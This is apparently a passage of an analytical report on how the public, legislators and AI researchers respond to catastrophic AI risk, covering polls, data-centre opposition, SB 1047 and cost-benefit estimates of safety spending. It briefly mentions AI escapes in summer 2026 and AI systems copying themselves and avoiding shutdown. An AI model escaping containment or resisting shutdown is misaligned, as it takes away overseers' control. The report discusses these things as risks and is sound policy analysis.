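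In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and estimated that 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. In June it asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 59% agreed. The statement's famous signatories may have persuaded some people, but hardly enough to explain the gap. The Harvard audience survey found the same kind of gap between priority and probability.

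Pollsters who ask only about extinction may also miss the catastrophe that people find most believable. In September 2026, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In YouGov's April poll, 72% were concerned that AI would help create harmful weapons, compared with 45% who were concerned about the end of the human race, though such weapons could be drones as easily as engineered plagues.

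Questions about policy give steadier results. In April 2026, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, so many people who did not fear extinction must have wanted it too. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards even if they slowed development. When asked about pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in an October AP-NORC poll. However, none of the polls asked what people would give up for a slower pace.

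### What people do about it

In February 2026, about 300 people joined a London protest held by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk. It was the group's largest protest so far, and the organisers called it a major step forward. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project.

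Joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition, so these two numbers aren't directly comparable, though campaigners like to compare them. On signatures alone, the campaign against superintelligence compares much better, with more than 71,000 people signing the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition. But those people could live anywhere in the world, and companies went on building more capable models. The Pennsylvania signatures came from people whom local officials could expect to vote in the next election.

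The Pennsylvania campaign was one of many. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres, over twice as many as at the start of the year. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Most opponents were worried about water, electricity bills and noise, so a group could succeed by keeping a data centre out of its county, even if the company built the same one 50 miles away.

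Ordinary use of AI is harder to interpret. In the Yahoo News survey in which 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This doesn't show that the fear is insincere, because one person giving up chatbots would make no noticeable difference to the risk of extinction, just as one person giving up flying makes no noticeable difference to the climate. A better reason for doubt is that people don't vote on such fears. In a 2021 survey, more than half of young people agreed that humanity was doomed because of climate change, but no great surge of support for green parties followed.

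### AI in the 2026 elections

In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% chose AI or data centres, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers. If legislators relied on their staff's judgement, they had little electoral reason to spend time on AI before September.

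Donors took the subject more seriously than voters did. A super PAC (a fund that can spend without limit on elections) aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group meant to counter it. Spending this much makes sense even when voters are not paying attention, because a candidate who expects attack ads may avoid the subject, and the ads can be about something else.

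AI reached voters most directly through local disputes. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado, endorsed by Bernie Sanders, ran for office for the first time, opposing a $165 billion data centre. Such contests made AI an election issue in some places, but as a question of land, water and power. Nationally, the priorities Gallup reported in late October make it hard to treat the Democrats' victory as a mandate for AI safety. Senators who promised in November to act on AI were responding to one another and to the news as much as to the electorate.

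### Does talk of extinction put people off?

Some campaigners think they have caused part of this problem by leading with the wrong message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI might cause extinction but argue that talking about it will not mobilise the public. When few voters care about an issue, they write, officials and organised interests decide the outcome, and the technology lobby is well organised. Safety advocates therefore need the public to make demands, and three years of warnings about extinction had not led it to do so.

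They give three psychological reasons:

- People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by dismissing the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid progress in AI feel unrealistic.
- People engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

A parent can imagine a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot much more easily than human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement and the British summit, but searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when such suicides were in the news. They also cite a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When they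 tested messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise the public, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.

The message test is the strongest part of the paper's case, and the psychology is the weakest. A story about a child's suicide also reminds people of death, yet by the paper's account it held the public's attention. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that helped change opinion, presents a similar difficulty. The paper's explanation is that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This is plausible, but it suggests that familiarity matters more than fear of death. The search data are weak evidence too, since a frightened person may never search for "AI extinction". Coxon's resignation has since shown that a blunt warning can spread very widely, but not that it leads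 people to protest.

An independent experiment supports this finding. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index appears to be relative, because the top score is exactly 100, so the 14 does not mean that only 14% would act. The trial is better evidence about behaviour than an ordinary poll because more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

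In both studies, extinction mobilised people least, but the studies differ on what mobilised them most. Concern about jobs mobilised people very well in one and only moderately in the other, even though worry about work is clearly growing. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. McClain and Park (2026) describe rising concern about job loss among the young in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. People may worry about losing work to AI without seeing how to stop it, whereas people worried about a data centre can go to a scheduled planning meeting where it will be voted on.

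Different audiences also need different messages. ControlAI talks openly about extinction, and its small team has persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back its campaign. Unlike someone who sees an advertisement, a legislator in a private meeting can ask questions for an hour and has the power to act on the answers.

### Would one worry lead to another?

Even if nearer harms mobilise more people, those people may not ask for protection against catastrophe. A company can satisfy a town by paying for its own electricity and recycling its water. A government can retrain displaced workers and keep children off companion chatbots. All of this could happen without anyone testing whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon. When voters have specific concerns, legislators can also address just those, as the House did when it took up data centres during the September panic.

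Advocates of the indirect approach reply that a narrow complaint can produce a broad law. Their main example is the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager. The coroner found that the large amount of harmful material she had seen online contributed to her death, and her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act. The Act gave a regulator wide powers over online platforms, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. A law on children and chatbots might create an office with the staff and legal powers to examine frontier models later. But the Online Safety Act grew to cover more harms of roughly the same kind. Moving from harmful content to loss of control over AI would be a much larger step, and the office would need different experts.

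Blocking data centres is more directly connected to catastrophic risk, because developers need enormous computing power to train frontier models. Enough local victories could slow developers down, whatever the protesters' motives. But those victories could also push construction to places with weaker rules, and they would not make the models safer in the meantime.

In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. That undermines the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems, and it means campaigners need not choose a single message. The experiments did not test whether anger about an immediate problem, such as a power bill, makes people more afraid of losing control of AI.

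Events may sway voters more than either message. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. The magazine's political data director, Lakshya Jain, compared AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it will take a crisis to make voters care about AI.

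## Is silence a lack of concern, or disagreement?

In 2023 most of the AI researchers who answered a large survey gave advanced AI at least a 5% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. That year only 1.5% of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences were about safety. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk, which the governor vetoed. Most of the bill's best-known opponents attacked the bill rather than the idea that AI could be dangerous. Inaction can therefore hide considerable concern among people who know the subject. There is less evidence about national politicians, but outside the United States it suggests that many have never thought about the risk.

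### Five ways to do nothing

If five members of a parliament have never given a speech or proposed a law about catastrophic AI risk, each could have a different reason.

| Reason for inaction | Evidence that would reveal it | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the risk | Cannot explain the argument when asked | A clear explanation |
| Considered it and rejected it | Can explain the argument and say which step fails | New evidence about that step |
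| Thinks it serious but distant | Gives a tiny probability for the next ten years and a much larger one for later | Earlier forecasts of very capable AI |
| Thinks it serious but opposes the proposed remedies | Supports a different measure against the same risk | A better proposal |
| Concerned but silent | Says more in confidence than on the record | Colleagues who speak first |

Campaigners who misjudge why a legislator is silent will waste their effort. A legislator who already fears loss of control of AI but dislikes a licensing bill doesn't need another briefing on that risk.

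Some people fit none of the five neatly. Representative Ted Lieu, for example, spoke about the risk and did not oppose a remedy, but did not yet have one. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), he said he was still worried about existential risk, a year after signing the Center for AI Safety's statement. But he found it complicated to work out how to stop AI from helping people build chemical or biological weapons, and said he and his colleagues were "still gathering data".

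### Has anyone explained it to them?

Segerie estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He specifies in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that he means they haven't had the conversation, not that they had it and disagreed, so his claim is about ignorance. He relies mainly on two years of meetings in European and international institutions. By his account, the typical senior policymaker he meets does not know that serious people see a big problem. He also mentions people in charge of AI in a government who did not know what a jailbreak is (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules).

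Segerie has not published a list of the people he has in mind or a record of how many he has met. His meetings may also be unrepresentative. An official who has already examined the argument and rejected it has little reason to meet an AI safety think tank, so he would underestimate how many such officials there are. But officials who agree to meet him are probably more curious about AI than their colleagues, which would make him underestimate ignorance. His other evidence, the UN submissions, covers only what organisations chose to write, so it doesn't show what ministers have discussed. He accepts that some officials have discussed the risk and dismissed it, and says he knows less about the United States.

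Ignorance is still a plausible explanation. The argument for loss of control has several steps, and few politicians have the technical background to work through them alone. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023 and found that many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. But these were local officials, not the people Segerie means, and the survey was about AI in general. National legislators have rarely, if ever, been surveyed in confidence about how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

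Ignorance explains less of the silence in Washington. Senate leaders held a forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023. Their road map for AI legislation, published the following May, mentioned existential risk only once, according to Roll Call, in a statement that some participants at a briefing were "quite concerned" while others were more optimistic. The senators who wrote it had plainly heard the argument. After September 2026, it is hard to believe that many members of Congress were still unaware of the claim that AI could kill everyone, though reading about a viral post is not the same as having a serious conversation about the risk.

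### People who know the argument and reject it

In Solender's report, a senior House Democrat said of Jacob Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker had met enough people with extreme predictions to have an opinion of them, but that remark doesn't show whether the lawmaker had found a flaw in the argument or merely disliked the tone. Critics who publish their reasons are easier to classify.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and over decades, because hospitals, courts and factories are slow to adopt new methods, even ones that work. They also deny that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power. In their view, a system's power depends on what people let it control, and people can limit that with audits,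 monitoring, restricted permissions and ordinary computer security. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build advanced models, because they think restrictions would concentrate power in a few hands.

Someone who believes this has good reason to oppose emergency laws. Events can also test the view, which would look much weaker if organisations quickly handed important decisions to AI, or if ordinary security repeatedly failed to contain it. The escapes of summer 2026 are some evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a security failure calls for better security, and that people did regain control.

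The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI mainly helps the industry. It said the promise that AGI will soon arrive and solve climate change gives governments an excuse to approve data centres now and regulate later. It argued that warnings about existential risk also help the industry, because they present flawed products as all-powerful and encourage a race with China. The June 2025 hearing gives some support to the point about a race, since Representative Dusty Johnson responded to frightening testimony by asking whether safety would slow the country down.

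The institute also cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has become far more capable since that survey was done in early 2025, so the survey is no longer a good reason for confidence. The argument about who benefits does not depend on the survey, but it doesn't show that the risk is small either, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

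AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, is harder to classify. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, but they object to making AGI the centre of the debate. They think this treats a technology that people could choose not to build as inevitable, and that estimates of its danger are personal guesses presented as mathematics. They particularly distrust calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, because no present injustice could outweigh the result.

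That objection works against some philosophers but not everyone who worries about extinction. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Loi and colleagues would still say, correctly, that nobody knows whether 1% is the right number. They also point out that human rights violations can weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any large threat, and that people who study existential risk give this possibility less attention than they give misaligned AI.

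A classifier that labelled AlgorithmWatch "unconcerned" would therefore be wrong. Thorstad is a clearer example of someone who has considered the power-seeking argument and found it inadequate, and he thinks policy interest is greater than the arguments for the risk justify.

### What AI researchers say when asked

Some informed people reject the risk, but surveys suggest that only a minority of AI researchers dismiss it outright. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 58% of them gave at least 5%. Most were not pessimists, since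 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

The survey also asked each respondent one of three direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% among people asked about AI advances of any kind, and 10% among people asked only about human inability to control AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because loss of control is just one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mismatch shows that the answers are rough.

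Critics think the survey exaggerates concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who already believed in existential risk. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so the survey could overstate concern if worried researchers were much more likely to answer.

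AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the result. But an estimate from someone who can't remember thinking about a subject is very weak evidence about AI, even if it shows that the person doesn't rule the danger out.

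The figures are also old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still compared 241 AI models' answers to one of the extinction questions with those of researchers surveyed in 2023.

A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025. They thought that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The result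 suggests that experts see serious near-term harm as a real possibility, but it can't show whether they had become more worried about extinction.

### Serious, but not yet

Many researchers accept the problem but put it off. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents who read it, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. The survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, which may help explain the lack of urgency.

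*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found the same combination in a smaller survey of 111 AI experts. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking about misuse, which doesn't require AGI.

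Disagreement about AI risk can also look larger than it is when people are asked only about existential catastrophe this century. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and widened the question to include a major fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the sceptics' long-term worry as one of the project's most thought-provoking results.

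Waiting can be reasonable, because rules or safety methods designed decades too early may suit a technology that nobody ends up building. But this argument depends on AGI being distant, and between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast date for machines that outperform humans at everything moved 13 years closer. People who are waiting because they think AGI is distant should become more active as such forecasts shorten. If they don't, they probably had another reason for waiting. For politicians, that reason may be the electoral calendar, since, as Segerie puts it, nobody prioritises a problem they expect to arrive after they have left office.

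### Serious, but not this law

People can worry about AI without wanting to slow it down. Grace and colleagues asked researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower pace was chosen by 35%, the current one by 27% and a faster one by 39%. Of all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the random group asked about speed was typical, more than a fifth of respondents must have given that estimate while preferring the current pace or a faster one.

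Dean Ball's fear that early laws will lock in mistakes is the best-known version of this position in American policy. Segerie puts the risk of AI takeover at about 50%, and thinks he and Ball disagree mainly because Ball's estimate is much lower.

The benefit of a law depends partly on how likely catastrophe is. A law that removed a tenth of the risk would lower a 50% chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, but a 1% chance by only a tenth of a point. With human survival at stake, even a tenth of a point would justify a lot of clumsy regulation. Ball's case is therefore strongest if the law would achieve nothing, or would increase the danger by slowing careful developers more than reckless ones. Someone who expected the law to increase the danger would have more reason to oppose it the more they feared catastrophe.

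California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to infer people's beliefs about AI risk from their opposition to a bill. The bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill passed both chambers by wide margins before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

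| Opponent | Main stated reasons | What they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom | The bill singled out large models, whatever people used them for, and could give false reassurance about small ones | The remedy |
| OpenAI | The federal government should regulate frontier safety, and a state law would slow innovation | The remedy |
| Fei-Fei Li, computer scientist | The bill would harm openly shared models and university research | The remedy |
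| Nancy Pelosi, US representative | The bill was "well-intentioned but ill informed" | The remedy |
| Zoe Lofgren, US representative | The bill favoured hypothetical dangers over present harms, and technical standards were not ready | Both, in part |
| Andrew Ng, computer scientist | Governments should regulate uses of AI, not the technology, and fears of extinction are overblown | Both |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | Existential risk is an illusion, and such rules would damage open research | Both, but mainly the risk |

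These seven are prominent opponents, not a random sample, but four of them objected to the remedy without disputing the danger. Newsom explicitly acknowledged the danger, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law about the same risk, which is strong evidence that his objection to the remedy was sincere.

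The later behaviour of other critics of SB 1047 is also informative. Representative Ro Khanna joined Lofgren and six other Democrats from California in urging a veto, and then raised compulsory safety checks at the June 2025 hearing. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July 2024. After legislators made many of them, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic would have had little reason to change its position if it had been hiding a general dislike of regulation.

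Stated reasons can still mislead, because attacking a bill's details is easier than telling worried voters that they have nothing to fear. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 largely on behalf of start-ups and open research. The firm officially objected to the remedy, but its co-founder Marc Andreessen evidently rejected the risk as well, having written in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a category error. IBM was more open about holding both views. According to Roll Call, the company's chief privacy officer told a Senate briefing that AI was not an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing system.

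In the Senate talks of September 2026, too, the participants accepted that there was a problem and could not agree on a text.

### Worried in private

The last possibility is that people are afraid and keep quiet. A politician who talks about extinction may look foolish, annoy donors or lose influence over more ordinary AI bills. Coxon describes such silence at AI companies, and Segerie at think tanks. The Democratic offices that objected to NOTUS's labels seemed wary of even mild criticism of AI.

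A member's record can't rule out hidden concern, though, because anyone who says nothing might be secretly afraid. The claim needs separate evidence, which survey researchers can collect with a list experiment. They give half the participants four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could cause human extinction within my lifetime". Participants report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the average is 2.1 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement.

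But the method needs many participants. With 100 legislators in each half, the margin of error would be close to 30 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% would mean almost nothing. The method would work better for parliamentary staff and civil servants, because there are thousands of them. Segerie suggests a simpler method, an anonymous joint statement for officials and company insiders to sign. That would show that private concern exists but not how common it is, since people who weren't worried wouldn't sign.

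An AI researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance in a survey may spend their career on medical imaging because that is what they were trained to do. A count of papers would miss their concern, but the gap between their survey answers and their papers doesn't show that they are hiding anything.

### Does hearing the argument change minds?

Explaining the risk should change many minds if most silent people have never considered it, but few if they have considered and rejected it. Studies of how people respond to hearing the case can help show which is more common.

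At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

| Familiarity with the topic beforehand | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
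| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

One other person had heard nothing about the topic. Across the whole group, 61% did not change their estimate, and the average rose from about 51% to 57%. Newcomers changed their estimates most, as Segerie's account predicts. The experts' 20% is only two people, too few to show that expertise makes people more sceptical.

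The audience had chosen to come and was unusually worried to begin with. 93% already called extinction risk a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who would have found the idea ridiculous probably didn't attend. Some attendees may have given higher answers afterwards to be agreeable, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The study is evidence that an hour of discussion can change the views of interested newcomers, but a busy minister who did not ask for the meeting might react quite differently.

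Field's survey suggests that reading a short text does little to raise concern among people who already work in AI. Each participant read either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the final part, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

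Field still thinks that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and self-preservation. Those who knew the concept were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who naturally know the vocabulary and share the concern. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had barely thought about the subject had the same median risk estimate as everyone else.

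The Forecasting Research Institute's project is the toughest test, because its participants spent weeks in April and May 2023 reading each other's arguments and looking for the source of their disagreement. Neither side moved much, with the worried group's median falling from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rising from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants also searched for questions that would be settled before 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Disagreement that lasts through this much discussion comes from different assumptions about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust a long argument about something unprecedented, not from a lack of information.

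Explaining the risk seems to persuade people who have no settled view, but hardly anyone who has one. Briefings could still shift opinion in a legislature considerably, because most members are not experts and many have no settled view. They will have much less effect where people already know the subject and are arguing about remedies.

### What to do with people who take no position

Climate researchers have faced a similar problem. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues published a study of the abstracts from 11,944 scientific papers on global warming or global climate change. The study became famous for finding a 97% consensus that humans were causing the warming.

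| Position in the abstract | Share of all abstracts | Share of abstracts that took a position |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing global warming | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Humans are not causing it, or hardly | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| The cause is uncertain | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position | 66.4% | Left out |

Both columns are correct, but their percentages are based on different sets of papers. The 97% is the level of agreement among abstracts that addressed the cause of warming. Applying it to all the papers is wrong, and critics who quoted the 33% as if all the other papers disagreed were just as wrong. Leaving out the silent papers was reasonable because scientists seldom restate what their field already accepts. Biologists, for example, don't begin every paper by affirming evolution.

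Segerie's commenter found that 108 of the 1,534 UN submissions expressed worry about loss of control and at most 15 were sceptical or neutral. By the same arithmetic, at least 88% of the submissions that mentioned loss of control expressed worry about it, though 93% of all submissions did not. Quoting the 88% alone would be much more misleading than quoting Cook's figure, because AI has no established consensus that the silent organisations might be taking for granted. Organisations that think the danger is nonsense also have little reason to devote any of their 300 words to it.

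Cook's team was able to check some of the silent papers by asking authors to rate their own work. By the authors' ratings, 36% of papers took no position, a much lower share than the team had found by reading abstracts alone. Of the papers that did take one, 97% again endorsed the consensus. A researcher could do the same for AI by sending each legislator's office the record of what the member has said, even if it is blank, and asking whether it reflects the member's view. NOTUS did something similar when it wrote to every member of Congress, but it asked about AI in general and printed the answers under the members' names.

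## How large a response would be enough?

Forty members of Congress, 45 organisations or 8% of conference papers could be far too little, about right or too much. Anyone who calls the response inadequate has to say what an adequate one would be. People who argue about AI risk use at least five standards, often without saying which, and a response can meet one but fail another. They ask whether more effort would do enough good to justify the resources it takes, how the effort compares with what people do about other dangers, whether companies and governments use the safety measures they already know about, whether the responsible bodies have examined the claims about AI risk, and whether rules change as fast as the technology.

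### What is the risk worth in dollars?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on one statistical life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones compared this with US GDP per person, which he put at about $85,000. GDP per person has since risen to roughly $90,000, based on Gilson's (2026) report in January 2026 that 1% of US GDP was more than $310 billion. On this reasoning, Americans should still be willing to give up more than a year's GDP to remove a 1% risk of extinction.

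They would not have to pay the $100,000 all at once, because it buys several decades of remaining life. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, the cost is 5% to 10% of income a year. The calculation puts no value on future generations, so it doesn't depend on any philosophical view about people not yet born.

The best amount to spend depends on whether money can remove the risk. In his full model, Jones assumes a single moment of danger ten years from now, with a 1% chance of killing everyone. He also assumes that half of that risk will remain however much people spend, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives.

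| Change to the assumptions | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The table makes the result look sturdier than it is, because it changes one assumption at a time. Jones also gives a rough test for whether to spend anything at all:

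effectiveness × years available × value of the removable risk > 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, here 0.5. There are ten years available. After allowing for the ten-year wait, an average life is worth about 120 years of income, so removing half of a 1% risk is worth 0.6 of a year's income. Multiplying 0.5, 10 and 0.6 gives 3, well above the 1 needed to justify spending. If the risk were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the right amount to spend would be zero. Under Jones's other assumptions, the exact risk above which spending is justified is about a quarter of 1%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate far above that, but the sceptical forecasters who debated the question that year put the risk at 0.12% by 2100.

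Jones ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The answers averaged 8.1% of GDP. They were at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

Jones had to assume his inputs, which is probably why he tried so many. The more serious objection concerns effectiveness, since nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, estimated that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. He later changed the 7% to 19%, as *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* records. One well-informed person's reconsideration therefore lowered the share of the risk that the agreement would remove from 84% to 58%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a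 company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research early on, and found that a 25% chance of catastrophe fell to 14%. But Gan describes this as a scenario built from risk judgments, so it doesn't measure how well safety research works in practice.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that models like Jones's assume that misaligned superintelligence will harm people. Anyone who rejects that assumption will use a much lower number in the first step.

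Actual spending is far below anything in the table. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 list of philanthropic donors, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Some money is counted twice because one donor gave it to another, and the 2026 estimate for one large donor is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The 2026 total is about 0.006% of US GDP, less than a hundredth of Jones's 1%.

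Philanthropy is only part of the total. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Political donations are a further source, and by October 2026 they were large enough that Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) treated them as a new force in the midterms. The biggest unknown is what AI companies spend on safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, and Gan assumes 5% for a typical leading company. A deliberately generous estimate would apply that 5% to all AI investment worldwide, which Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts at over $1 trillion. That would be about $50 billion, still only a sixth of 1% of US GDP.

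Governments need not give the missing $260 billion to safety researchers, because "spending" in Jones's model includes output that people give up. The 1,100 or so people that McAleese counted in the field could not sensibly spend Jones's 1%, which would come to about $280 million each. During the Covid pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, mainly through closures, to fight a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones says only that a society accepted this loss, not that it was the right amount. If a rule delayed a profitable model by six months, the lost output would also count as spending, and the rule would need few extra researchers.

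More money may be coming. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If it comes true, the people who check those companies will rely on money from the companies' success.

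### Is the climate movement a fair comparison?

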